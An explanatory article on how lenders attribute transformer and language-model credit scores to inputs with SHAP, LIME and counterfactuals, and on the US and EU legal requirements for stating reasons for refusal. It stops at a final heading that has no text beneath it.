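# Explaining transformer and language-model credit decisions with post-hoc methods

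## How transformers and language models enter credit decisions, and how attribution works

A post-hoc explanation of a credit decision describes why a model scored an applicant as it did, and is produced after training without changing the model. Lenders need these explanations partly because several countries legally require them to give reasons for a refusal. They usually use attribution, which gives each part of the input a signed number for how far it moved the output. Lenders adopted attribution for models that take one row of applicant data and return one number. Some lenders now use transformers, the neural-network design behind systems such as ChatGPT, and researchers have also tried giving a language model the whole application as text. Both approaches change what counts as an input, and using text can also change the output, so the older attribution methods need rework before they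 can support the reasons lenders give.

### Scores, default probabilities and cut-offs

Most lending models estimate a probability of default, which *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals et al., 2026) defines as the likelihood that a borrower defaults over a fixed horizon. Lenders apply this definition differently. At Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti et al., 2025) predicts whether a customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months after the scoring date. At the London-based Revolut, *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov et al., 2026) predicts default within the first 12 months of use. Because these models predict different outcomes, they could give the same person different probabilities without either being wrong.

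A credit score restates the probability on a scale that is handy for ranking people. A common convention is

$$\text{score} = A + B \ln\frac{1-p}{p},$$

where $p$ is the default probability, $(1-p)/p$ is the odds of repayment, and the lender picks $A$ and $B$ so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds. If 20 points double the odds, an applicant whose default risk rises from 10% to 40% loses about 52 points.

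The lender approves applicants on the safe side of a cut-off and refuses the rest, and may set further thresholds for credit limits and interest rates. It chooses the cut-off based on how much loss it will accept for how much lending. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) shows this trade-off in an evaluation at Slope, a US lender to small businesses. With one group of model inputs improved, Slope could approve 18.2% more applicants at the same loss rate, or cut the loss rate by 13.1% at the same approval rate.

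Attribution explains the score but not the cut-off. With a cut-off at 20% default risk, the lender refuses applicants at both 21% and 60%. Attribution explains how the model produced each figure, but the lender has to explain why it set the limit at 20%.

Credit scores have usually come from gradient-boosted trees. These are many small decision trees, each sorting applicants by thresholds on a few columns, whose outputs add up to the score. Baesens and colleagues call boosted trees, often paired with a post-hoc method, the standard solution for highly accurate scorecards. Nubank's production baseline used LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, on 291 columns that included credit bureau scores and summaries such as average spending over a period.

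### Attention

Transformers replace the trees' thresholds with attention. The input is a list of units, which may be columns, account entries or fragments of text, and the network holds a vector of numbers for each. To update unit $t$, it compares a "query" vector $q_t$ made from that unit with a "key" vector $k_j$ made from every unit $j$ that $t$ has access to (itself included), and turns the results into weights:

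$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_t \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one. Scaled comparisons of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The update for unit $t$ is the average of the units' "value" vectors under these weights, and the network repeats the operation over many layers.

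Designers can bias attention weights toward particular inputs. *TRUST-SCF* (Davoodabadi and Shakeri, 2026) models repayment delays and adds a term to each comparison that favours past transactions that are recent and used a similar share of the available credit. Whether attention weights can serve as explanations is a separate and disputed question. Attention matters here because it mixes information between units. After a few layers, the vector for a missed payment also carries information about the salary that arrived the week before, so removing one unit changes the vectors of the others.

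### Three routes into the decision

A tabular transformer uses the same row of data as a boosted tree. FT-Transformer, a 2021 design, turns each column's value into a vector and applies attention across the columns. Developers pre-train a tabular foundation model on a vast collection of mostly synthetic tables, and the lender does not train it further. The lender supplies a table of past borrowers with known outcomes and the new applicant's data, and the network returns a default probability in one pass without changing its parameters. Some versions retrieve only the past borrowers who resemble the applicant.

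Baesens and colleagues compared 33 classification methods on 14 loan-default datasets, and the newest tabular foundation models had the best average results. These models take data on past borrowers as part of their input when they make a decision, whereas a boosted tree keeps only the thresholds and leaf values learned from that data.

Some models take an account history as input, which is a sequence of events such as card payments, transfers or taps in an app. PRAGMA, Revolut's model, splits each event into fields and gives each field a key (such as "channel"), a value (such as "email") and a time. It sorts amounts into percentile buckets and gives each bucket its own token, or unit of input. Each merchant category also gets a single token, while free text is split into word fragments. One encoder compresses each event separately into a vector. A second does the same for the customer's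 profile, which includes the account plan, region, balance band and dates of milestones such as the first top-up. A third combines the results into one vector for the customer, and a small final layer turns that vector into a default probability.

Ostroukhov and colleagues pre-trained PRAGMA on 24 billion events from 26 million customer records. They hid single tokens, whole events or all the values of a field, and trained the network to restore them. The system keeps up to 6,500 events per history and drops the oldest beyond that. In the smallest version of the model, using the profile as well as events raised a measure of how well the model identifies the rare defaulters by 31.8% over events alone. A reason for a refusal could therefore lie in the history, the profile or a combination of the two.

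Nubank's model, nuFormer, uses a more compact encoding. A purchase at a bookshop on Friday 14 March becomes one token for the direction of the money, one of 21 tokens for the size of the amount, one each for month, day and weekday, and a few for fragments of the description. Braithwaite and colleagues pre-train the transformer to predict the next token. When tuning it for credit, they use the vector at the last position as a summary of the customer, because only that position has access to the full history. They then combine this summary with the bank's tabular data and train the two parts together, which they call joint fusion, so a nuFormer score depends on both the table and the transaction sequence.

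*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar model for Visa's card network. The model separates attributes that stay constant for a card, such as the issuing bank, from those that change with each purchase, and predicts both the next transaction and the network's response to the current one. Its main results are in detecting abnormal behaviour and in recommendation, but a lender could adapt the design for credit.

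Slope's CADENCE is a smaller transformer than PRAGMA, with 2.7 million parameters against 10 million to 1 billion, and it does a narrower job. It forecasts when each of a business's customers will next pay, when each supplier will next be due a payment, and how much each payment will be. Quantities such as the probability that a payment recurs then go into a separate default model as ordinary input columns.

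A language model can read a credit application once someone has serialised it, or written the row of data out as text: "Annual income 42,000. Card utilisation 87%. Missed payments in the last year: 1." The prompt ends by asking whether the applicant will default. The same model can also read loan documents that were never in a table. Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025), in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, reviewed 60 studies published between 2020 and 2025 and found several ways of using language models. Some researchers prompt a GPT model to judge credit risk from a handful of examples. Others use a smaller model such as BERT to extract a risk indicator from text, then pass it to boosted trees, which produce the score.

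Serialising transactions as text makes the input long. Braithwaite and colleagues count about 55 tokens per transaction, so a model with room for 2,048 tokens can hold roughly 37 transactions, while their own compact encoding fits about four times as many. Ostroukhov and colleagues also object that splitting a number into fragments of digits discards its magnitude and its order relative to other numbers. In the Nubank experiments, Braithwaite and colleagues gave a text version and a compact version about 30 transactions each, and the two performed almost identically, which suggests that the loss of numerical information is a smaller problem than the length. However, both versions also used the tabular columns, so the test is weaker evidence about a language model that has only the text.

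### What lenders use and what remains research

The best-documented deployment is Nubank's. Braithwaite and colleagues report that the bank uses nuFormer in credit decisions for all of its more than 100 million customers in one market, with a daily batch run that takes about five hours on 60 high-end graphics processors. The model predicts whether a customer would default if the bank raised their credit limit. Company statements and press coverage are consistent with this account. Bloomberg's *Nubank Says AI Helped the Firm Boost Clients’ Credit-Card Limits* (2025) reports that the chief financial officer credited AI with better underwriting, and Nubank's *Nu Holdings Ltd Reports Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Financial Results* names nuFormer as the model used in Brazilian credit underwriting. According to Nubank's *CTO details AI transformation strategy built on data* (2026), by June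 2026 the bank was using the model in its largest credit segment in Brazil and expanding it to personal loans, Mexico and Colombia.

In the United States, Affirm uses a transformer in live underwriting of loans to shoppers at checkout. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) describes a model that learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history. It approves some people whom the earlier models declined, including people with no FICO score, the most familiar American credit score. This case matters for explanation because a US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the reasons.

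It is less clear whether Revolut uses PRAGMA to decide loans. In August 2026, Revolut (2026) described PRAGMA as powering "real-time risk assessment" and claimed 2.3 times higher accuracy at identifying default risk. But the company says its gains came from runs on historical data, and the 2.3 figure matches the 130.2% relative improvement that Ostroukhov and colleagues measured offline. Neither source identifies a loan that PRAGMA decides. The conference slides *Evaluating the Contribution of Open Banking Data to Credit Scoring Performance* (2025) describe a boosted-tree model for a lending channel that Revolut was then planning, which suggests that its credit work still included tree models in late 2025.

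Wu and Huang tested CADENCE on production loan applications at Slope, but they say the system in production is an older one based on frequency analysis. The evidence for tabular foundation models is a benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, who treat adoption by lenders as still to come. The role of language models is less clear. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. A drafted memo can influence a loan officer without producing a score, and the studies in Golec and AlabdulJalil's review are research. The firm evidence of transformers deciding credit at scale therefore concerns models applied to account histories.

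### Dividing a score among its inputs

The attribution method with the widest use in lending comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide the winnings of a team among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is present. For a credit model the members are the inputs and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

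$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest are filled in with data from a reference group of other applicants. The bracket is the change in output from adding $i$ to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all orderings.

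An invented applicant has high card utilisation (a large share of the card limit in use) and one missed payment. The model predicts a default risk of 10% for the reference, 18% with high utilisation only, 22% with a missed payment only, and 40% with both.

| Order of adding the inputs | Points from utilisation | Points from missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, then missed payment | 18 − 10 = 8 | 40 − 18 = 22 |
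| Missed payment, then utilisation | 40 − 22 = 18 | 22 − 10 = 12 |
| Average | 13 | 17 |

Shapley values attribute 13 percentage points to utilisation and 17 to the missed payment, which together account for the full rise from 10% to 40%. Separately, utilisation would add 8 points and the missed payment 12. The remaining 10 points come from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the other, and the Shapley method splits them evenly between the two.

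The 13 points are a Shapley value, which is a share of the difference between the model's estimate for this applicant and the reference. A different reference would give different shares. The Shapley value does not predict how much the estimate would change if the applicant paid the card down. If nothing else changed, the estimate would fall by 18 points, from 40% to 22%.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total; two inputs with identical effects get equal shares; an input that never changes the output gets zero; and when two games are added together, so are the shares. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for a model's predictions. Baesens and colleagues link its popularity in the industry to this game-theoretic foundation.

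LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, generates many altered copies of the applicant's profile and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attributions. On the four combinations above, with equal weights, LIME would also return 13 and 17. As the weights concentrate on the applicant's own profile, the attributions move towards 18 and 22, which add up to 40 rather than the 30-point gap. Whoever runs LIME has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance from the original, and the attributions depend on that choice.

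### Why SHAP suited boosted trees

A boosted-tree scorecard has fixed, named columns. "Utilisation" means the same thing for every applicant, so a lender can write one reason for each column and reuse it. The scorecard also outputs a number, which the Shapley formula requires because every term in it is a subtraction.

The remaining obstacle was computation. With Nubank's 291 columns, the formula requires evaluating about $4 \times 10^{87}$ groups of inputs. Lundberg and colleagues developed an algorithm that avoids this for trees. When a split uses a column that is missing from the group, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training borrowers who went that way. It tracks all the possible groups together as it moves down the tree, so it never has to list them. Because a boosted model is a sum of trees, Shapley's condition on added games lets the algorithm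 treat each tree separately and add the results. The work grows with the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. A thousand trees of depth six need on the order of 2.3 million elementary steps, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second.

Given that rule for missing columns, the answer contains no sampling error. The trees in a boosted classifier normally sum to the log-odds of default, so the algorithm divides the log-odds.

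### What each route loses

A tabular transformer has named columns and a numerical output, as a tree model does, but the fast attribution algorithm for trees does not work on it because it has no branches to follow. Each new group of inputs therefore requires another run of the network. In a tabular foundation model, the past borrowers in the context also affect the score, so a lender that refreshes the context can change the attribution for an applicant whose own data have not changed. An attribution over columns does not show which past borrowers were responsible.

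Models of account histories still produce a number, but they have no fixed columns and cannot use the tree algorithm. One customer has 40 events and another has 6,000, and the 812th event in one history has no counterpart in the next. Combining a history with a table only partly solves this. Braithwaite and colleagues also tested a version in which LightGBM takes the transformer's summary vector alongside the ordinary columns. The tree algorithm would run on that model, but it would assign exact shares of the score to vector coordinates that mean nothing to an applicant. Slope's design avoids this problem by having the transformer output named quantities. An explanation of the default model's score can then include a low probability that a client's payment recurs, but not the transactions behind that forecast.

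All three conditions can fail with a language model. A serialised application still contains the field names, but the model receives it as fragments of text, which may split "87%" into two or three pieces, and the wording of the prompt is also an input. The output may be the word "refuse", whose probability can serve as a score if the lender has access to the model's internal probabilities. Without that access, the lender has only text and no scores to subtract. Each group of inputs again requires a new run, usually of a much larger network. If the input is a loan document rather than a table, the lender must first decide what the separate inputs are.

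## What the law and bank supervisors require of a stated reason

An applicant who is refused a loan needs a few true reasons to understand the refusal, correct an error in the data or contest the result. The bank's model validators, who work independently of the model's builders, need evidence from many applicants that the model works as intended and that the explanation method describes it accurately. The supervisor needs records to check both. US and EU statutes mainly set out what the applicant must receive. US validators and examiners work mostly from guidance that does not bind banks.

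### The US duty to give principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles applicants to a written statement of reasons for an adverse action. Adverse actions include refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing a requested increase in a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or that the applicant's score was too low is not enough, so a lender that relies on a score has to explain it.

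The Official Interpretations, a commentary published with Regulation B, also require the stated reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender therefore uses attributions internally to select and rank the factors, and Regulation B gives the applicant no right to see the numbers.

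The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies when the lender used a credit score or a report from an outside company. The lender must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. These factors explain only the outside score, so disclosing them does not satisfy ECOA, which requires reasons for the lender's own decision.

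### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm that is too opaque for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote described post-hoc explanation methods as approximations of the model and required lenders to be able to validate their accuracy, which the bureau thought might be impossible for less interpretable models.

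The second circular (CFPB, 2023) concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for a lender to tick. Ticking a reason is enough only if it is specific and was a principal reason for the decision. Under the circular, a lender that cuts a credit line because of where someone shops would probably need to disclose more than "purchasing history". This example applies more closely to transformers that read account histories than anything in the regulation itself does.

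Neither circular is in force. The bureau withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said that it would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. It objected that much of its past guidance imposed burdens beyond those in the statutes, but its examples concerned fees for account information and advances on wages, not credit notices.

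Lawyers disagree about how much changed. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in NCLC (2025) that the statutes, Regulation B and the Official Interpretations all stand as before, and that courts can still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive. But Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) had objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular conflicted with the law and created uncertainty. The dispute does not affect the core duty, because both circulars quoted it from Regulation B. Lenders no longer face an official statement that they must validate a post-hoc method before relying on it. They can still infer a duty to validate from the word "accurately", and the research group FinRegLab (2026) lists validating explainability techniques in their particular context as one step lenders can take to comply.

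The bureau has since amended Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments took effect on July 21, 2026. They remove the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. They also narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. They do not change the duty to give reasons.

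### The nearest thing to an approved method

No US rule names SHAP or LIME, but the Official Interpretations describe two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit-scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the cut-off, or it can make the same comparison with the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

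These methods assume a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, $f(x) = \sum_i s_i(x_i)$. On such a scorecard, adding factor $i$ changes the total by the same amount whatever the order, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = s_i(x_i) - \bar{s}_i,$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the reference group's average points for that factor. The commentary's two methods are thus Shapley attributions with two different reference groups, although the commentary predates SHAP.

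The choice of group can change the answer. In this invented case, the lender gives points for low utilisation and for a long credit history:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20 | 45 | 25 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 36 | 21 |

The first method ranks utilisation highest, and the second ranks length of history highest. Both methods are lawful. When there are many factors and room for only four reasons, the choice of method can also determine whether the applicant is told about a factor at all.

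A lender using a transformer can reasonably argue that SHAP extends the approved methods to a model without fixed points, but the argument is incomplete. Once inputs interact, a factor has no points of its own, so there is no scorecard result against which to judge whether the SHAP result is "substantially similar". The commentary does not specify how to divide an interaction among factors, or what counts as a factor when the input is a sequence of events or a passage of text.

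Regulation B is also hard to apply to a language model that reads an application and answers "refuse". The regulation defines a credit-scoring system as one that a developer has derived from data on creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants and validated statistically. Any other system is a "judgmental system". A general-purpose model working from a prompt would probably not meet the first definition, so it would count as judgmental. But the commentary on judgmental systems ties the reasons to the factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed, and it's possible that nobody reviewed the application. The rule fits better if a loan officer decides after reading a memo that a model drafted, in which case the reasons have to come from what the officer considered.

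### What bank supervisors ask for

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised its guidance on models in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces guidance from 2011 and covers development, validation, monitoring and governance. Validation includes checking whether a model's design is sound and comparing its predictions with outcomes. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The bulletin also rescinds the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

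The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which produce content or take actions. An opinion article in American Banker complained that this left bankers to work out the risks themselves. The guidance covers a tabular transformer that returns a default probability, but not a chatbot-style model that writes a verdict. A model such as Nubank's is harder to classify because it was trained to predict the next token in an account history but now produces a probability.

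The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for examiners. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. OCC (2026) focuses mainly on generative and agentic systems and lists credit decisions among the uses examiners may review. Examiners should treat AI as something that can change existing risks, such as credit and compliance risk, rather than as a separate risk category. The OCC suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however technically sophisticated the system is.

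The OCC's supervisory framework gives little detail on explanations. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of nine factors that a bank could weigh when classifying a use by risk. The framework does not change banks' legal obligations, and the OCC acknowledges in it that AI's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. The law firm's summary of the framework's components includes no attribution method or measure of accuracy. The framework creates no enforceable standards, though Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely.

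Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, considers the OCC's AI guidance for banks inadequate. In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group's AI director, Evan LeFlore, asks how a bank can call its processes credible if it cannot explain a denial. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. ECOA already guarantees reasons, so the guaranteed explanation adds little for most applicants. The audits would add more, because none of the federal documents requires anyone outside the bank to check that the stated reasons match the model.

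Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr's speeches that month on artificial intelligence and its implications for inequality and financial stability created no duties for lenders. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A lender could then give "rental history" as an accurate reason for an unlawful decision. PYMNTS adds that the applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record, since a lender that used a consumer report must identify the company that supplied it. An explanation method that merges inputs from several sources can lose the information needed for this disclosure.

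### Colorado's right to see the data

Colorado takes a different approach from Regulation B. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 1, 2027, banks must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show a refused customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct inaccuracies. PYMNTS (2026) reports in *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection.

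This right helps most where attribution works poorly. For example, someone whose account history contains another person's payment can find the mistake in the full data even if the attribution method missed it. But an account history can run to thousands of events, and a list of them does not show which ones mattered, so an applicant in Colorado will need both the federal reasons and the state disclosure.

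### Explanation rights in the European Union

In the EU, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as inadequate in an automated assessment.

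The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person the extent to which a change in their data would have led to a different result. It linked the explanation to the Article 22 right to contest an automated decision, which a person cannot use without understanding the decision.

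The suggested form is a counterfactual, which can give a different answer from a Shapley value. For the invented applicant in the previous section, card utilisation and the missed payment have Shapley values of 13 and 17 points, so both look important. If only the high utilisation were removed, the risk would be 22%, and a lender with a 20% cut-off would still refuse. If only the missed payment were removed, the risk would be 18%, and the lender would approve. The Shapley values do not show that only the second change reverses the decision.

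The Court also limited trade secrecy as a defence. If a company believes that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. This could matter for lenders that buy a language model from a vendor. The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court counted a credit agency's score as such a decision when a lender draws strongly on it, but a decision by an officer who independently weighs a model's memo may fall outside the right.

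Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person affected by a lender's decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation if the decision was based on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person made the final decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act classes most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

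The Digital Omnibus amendment has postponed the Act's duties for this class of system from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Whether the delay also applies to Article 86 is open to argument, because the article is outside the chapter that contains the main high-risk duties but depends on that chapter's classification of high-risk systems.

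Lenders will still have to explain their credit decisions despite the delay. From November 20, 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive will apply to automated creditworthiness assessments for consumer loans. It entitles consumers to receive a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, state their own view, and ask for a review of the decision. Neither the directive nor the AI Act prescribes an attribution method.

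The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, examined explainability from the supervisors' side in *Managing Explanations* (2025). Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and colleagues at its Financial Stability Institute find that many existing rules on model risk do not mention explainability and only imply it through requirements on documentation, validation and review. They warn that techniques such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate and unstable. They propose allowing some complex models with limited explainability when the models perform better and safeguards are adequate, with tighter limits on models that set a bank's required capital. This is advice to regulators and does not exempt lenders from telling applicants why they were refused.

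### Four tests for a stated reason

These texts support four tests that a lender can apply to any explanation before using it: whether the reason is faithful, specific, stable and open to challenge.

Faithfulness has the firmest legal basis. The Official Interpretations require reasons that accurately describe the factors actually scored, and the Court of Justice requires an account of the principles actually applied. A plausible reason that did not affect the score fails both requirements. Neither sets an acceptable margin of error or a way to measure error, so the lender must choose and justify a measure.

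Regulation B explicitly requires specific reasons, and the Court's demand for intelligible information and Article 86's reference to "main elements" suggest the same requirement. A lender has to name something the applicant can recognise, which excludes a coordinate of a transformer's summary vector. The law does not specify whether a reason should refer to a field, a token or an event, or how to report two factors that mattered only in combination.

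The stability test follows from the accuracy requirement, although no statute or ruling discussed here mentions stability. If a lender repeats the calculation for the same applicant and model and gets different principal reasons, it has no basis for certifying either list as the true one. But Regulation B allows different approved methods to produce different results, as the example with two reference groups showed. A sensible test therefore requires only that the lender fix its method and reference group in advance, and that the main reasons then stay the same after a rerun or an irrelevant change, such as rewording a prompt without altering its meaning. The lender is left to judge how much variation is too much.

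The right to challenge is strongest in Europe, where the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive let people contest a decision or seek a review. In the US, according to the 2022 circular, Congress intended the notices partly to help applicants correct mistakes, and Colorado will also give applicants access to the data. ECOA itself gives applicants no right to appeal or to inspect the attribution. Regulation B requires lenders to keep the information they used and the reasons they gave, for 25 months in consumer cases, but it does not list the model version, the prompt or the reference group among the records to keep. A lender that discards those cannot reproduce its explanation when an applicant disputes it.

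## Choosing the output, the units of input and the comparison applicant

To reproduce an attribution, a lender needs the model, the applicant's data and the same three choices: which output to explain, how to divide the input into parts, and whom to compare the applicant with. A boosted-tree scorecard largely settles the first two, but a lender using a language model has to make both. Choosing the comparison applicant is also harder with a language model, because the model may respond oddly to an incomplete or contradictory application.

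### A verdict, a written number or a token score

A lender can explain the verdict by coding refusal as 1 and approval as 0. For the invented applicant in the first section, the model predicted a default risk of 10% for the reference, 18% with high card utilisation, 22% with a missed payment and 40% with both. With a cut-off at 20%, these figures become 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the missed payment gets a Shapley value of 1 and utilisation gets 0. This matches the counterfactual in the previous section, where only removing the missed payment reversed the refusal. Unlike an attribution of the score, an attribution of the verdict takes the cut-off into account, but it ignores any change in risk that doesn't cross the cut-off. If the lender lowered the cut-off to 15%, either input alone would cause a refusal, and each would get 0.5 even though the model and the applicant hadn't changed.

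Verdicts are even less useful when a model rarely changes its answer. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala et al., 2025) tested ten open language models on loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Without examples in the prompt, the models often approved everyone or refused everyone. If a model refuses an application and every altered copy of it, every input gets a Shapley value of zero.

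In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) explained a probability instead, partly because SHAP is generally more informative on probabilities than on yes-or-no labels. They gave three small open models details of LendingClub loans and had each model write its estimated probability of full repayment as a decimal. A negative SHAP value therefore meant that a feature lowered the estimated probability of repayment. A lender that copies this design has to take its reasons for refusal from the features with the most negative values.

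Language models round the numbers they write. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), models rated their confidence in answers to knowledge questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Three values made up 83% of the ratings from GPT-5.2 and 92% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) found between 1 and 13 distinct levels of written confidence across 25 pairings of a model with a yes-or-no dataset, counting 10% and 90% as the same level. None of the datasets concerned credit.

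The written scores still ranked cases well, so rounding may do little harm to the lending decisions. It does more harm to attribution, which subtracts one score from another. If scores are rounded to the nearest 5%, the invented applicant's 18% and 22% both become 20%. Utilisation and the missed payment then get 15 points each instead of 13 and 17, so the lender can no longer tell which reason to list first. Averaging over many reference applicants smooths out some of the rounding, but the applicant's own score is still rounded.

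Sun and colleagues also describe an easy mistake with written scores. A model that answers "no" with 95% confidence gives a 5% probability of "yes". If the lender explains the 95% as if it were the probability of default, every sign in the attribution is wrong for that applicant.

Token scores avoid the rounding. Before a language model writes its answer, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a lender with access to these probabilities can read off those for "Yes" and "No". Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, do this with a model they fine-tuned on serialised tables. They take the ten most likely tokens at the start of the answer, add up the probabilities of each answer's variants, such as "Yes" and "yes", and rescale the totals to sum to one. Without this pooling, removing a field could shift probability from one spelling to another and look like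 a change in the prediction.

Access to token probabilities is the main obstacle. Sun and colleagues could study token scores only for models whose interfaces expose these probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes that the model write a number and the user weight each possible digit by its probability. If the model has a 60% chance of writing 3 as the first digit and a 40% chance of writing 4, the first digit counts as 3.4. This turned a coarse score into a nearly continuous one and ranked cases slightly better than the plain written number did. This method also needs access to token probabilities.

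Some attribution methods for language models explain a quantity other than the default probability. Chaudhary and colleagues measure how similar the answer probabilities stay to the originals when fields are removed, then rescale the results so that the least important field scores zero and the scores sum to one. A field that raised the risk and a field that lowered it can both score highly, because removing either one changes the probabilities. These scores suit a study of which fields matter, but a lender writing an adverse action notice needs to know whether each field raised or lowered the risk, so it would have to measure how the same removals change the default probability.

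### Random answers

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same application can get different written scores. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves that this removes the guarantee that the attributions add up to the total. As inputs are added one at a time, the Shapley formula adds each intermediate score once and subtracts it once, and the two have to cancel. Suppose the invented applicant's score with high utilisation alone is 18% on one run and 21% on the next. Adding utilisation first gives it 18 − 10 = 8 points, and then adding the missed payment gives that 40 − 21 = 19. The sum is 27, but the actual gap is 40 − 10 = 30.

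Naudot and colleagues make the attributions add up to the output again by storing the first answer for each group and reusing it. The stored answers are still random draws, so repeating the calculation with an empty store can give different attributions that also add up exactly. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) likewise notes that the exact match between attributions and output in ordinary models does not carry over easily to language models. Reading the token probabilities removes this source of variation because no answer is drawn at random. A lender limited to written scores can average several answers for each group, but this takes more model calls.

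### Probability or log-odds

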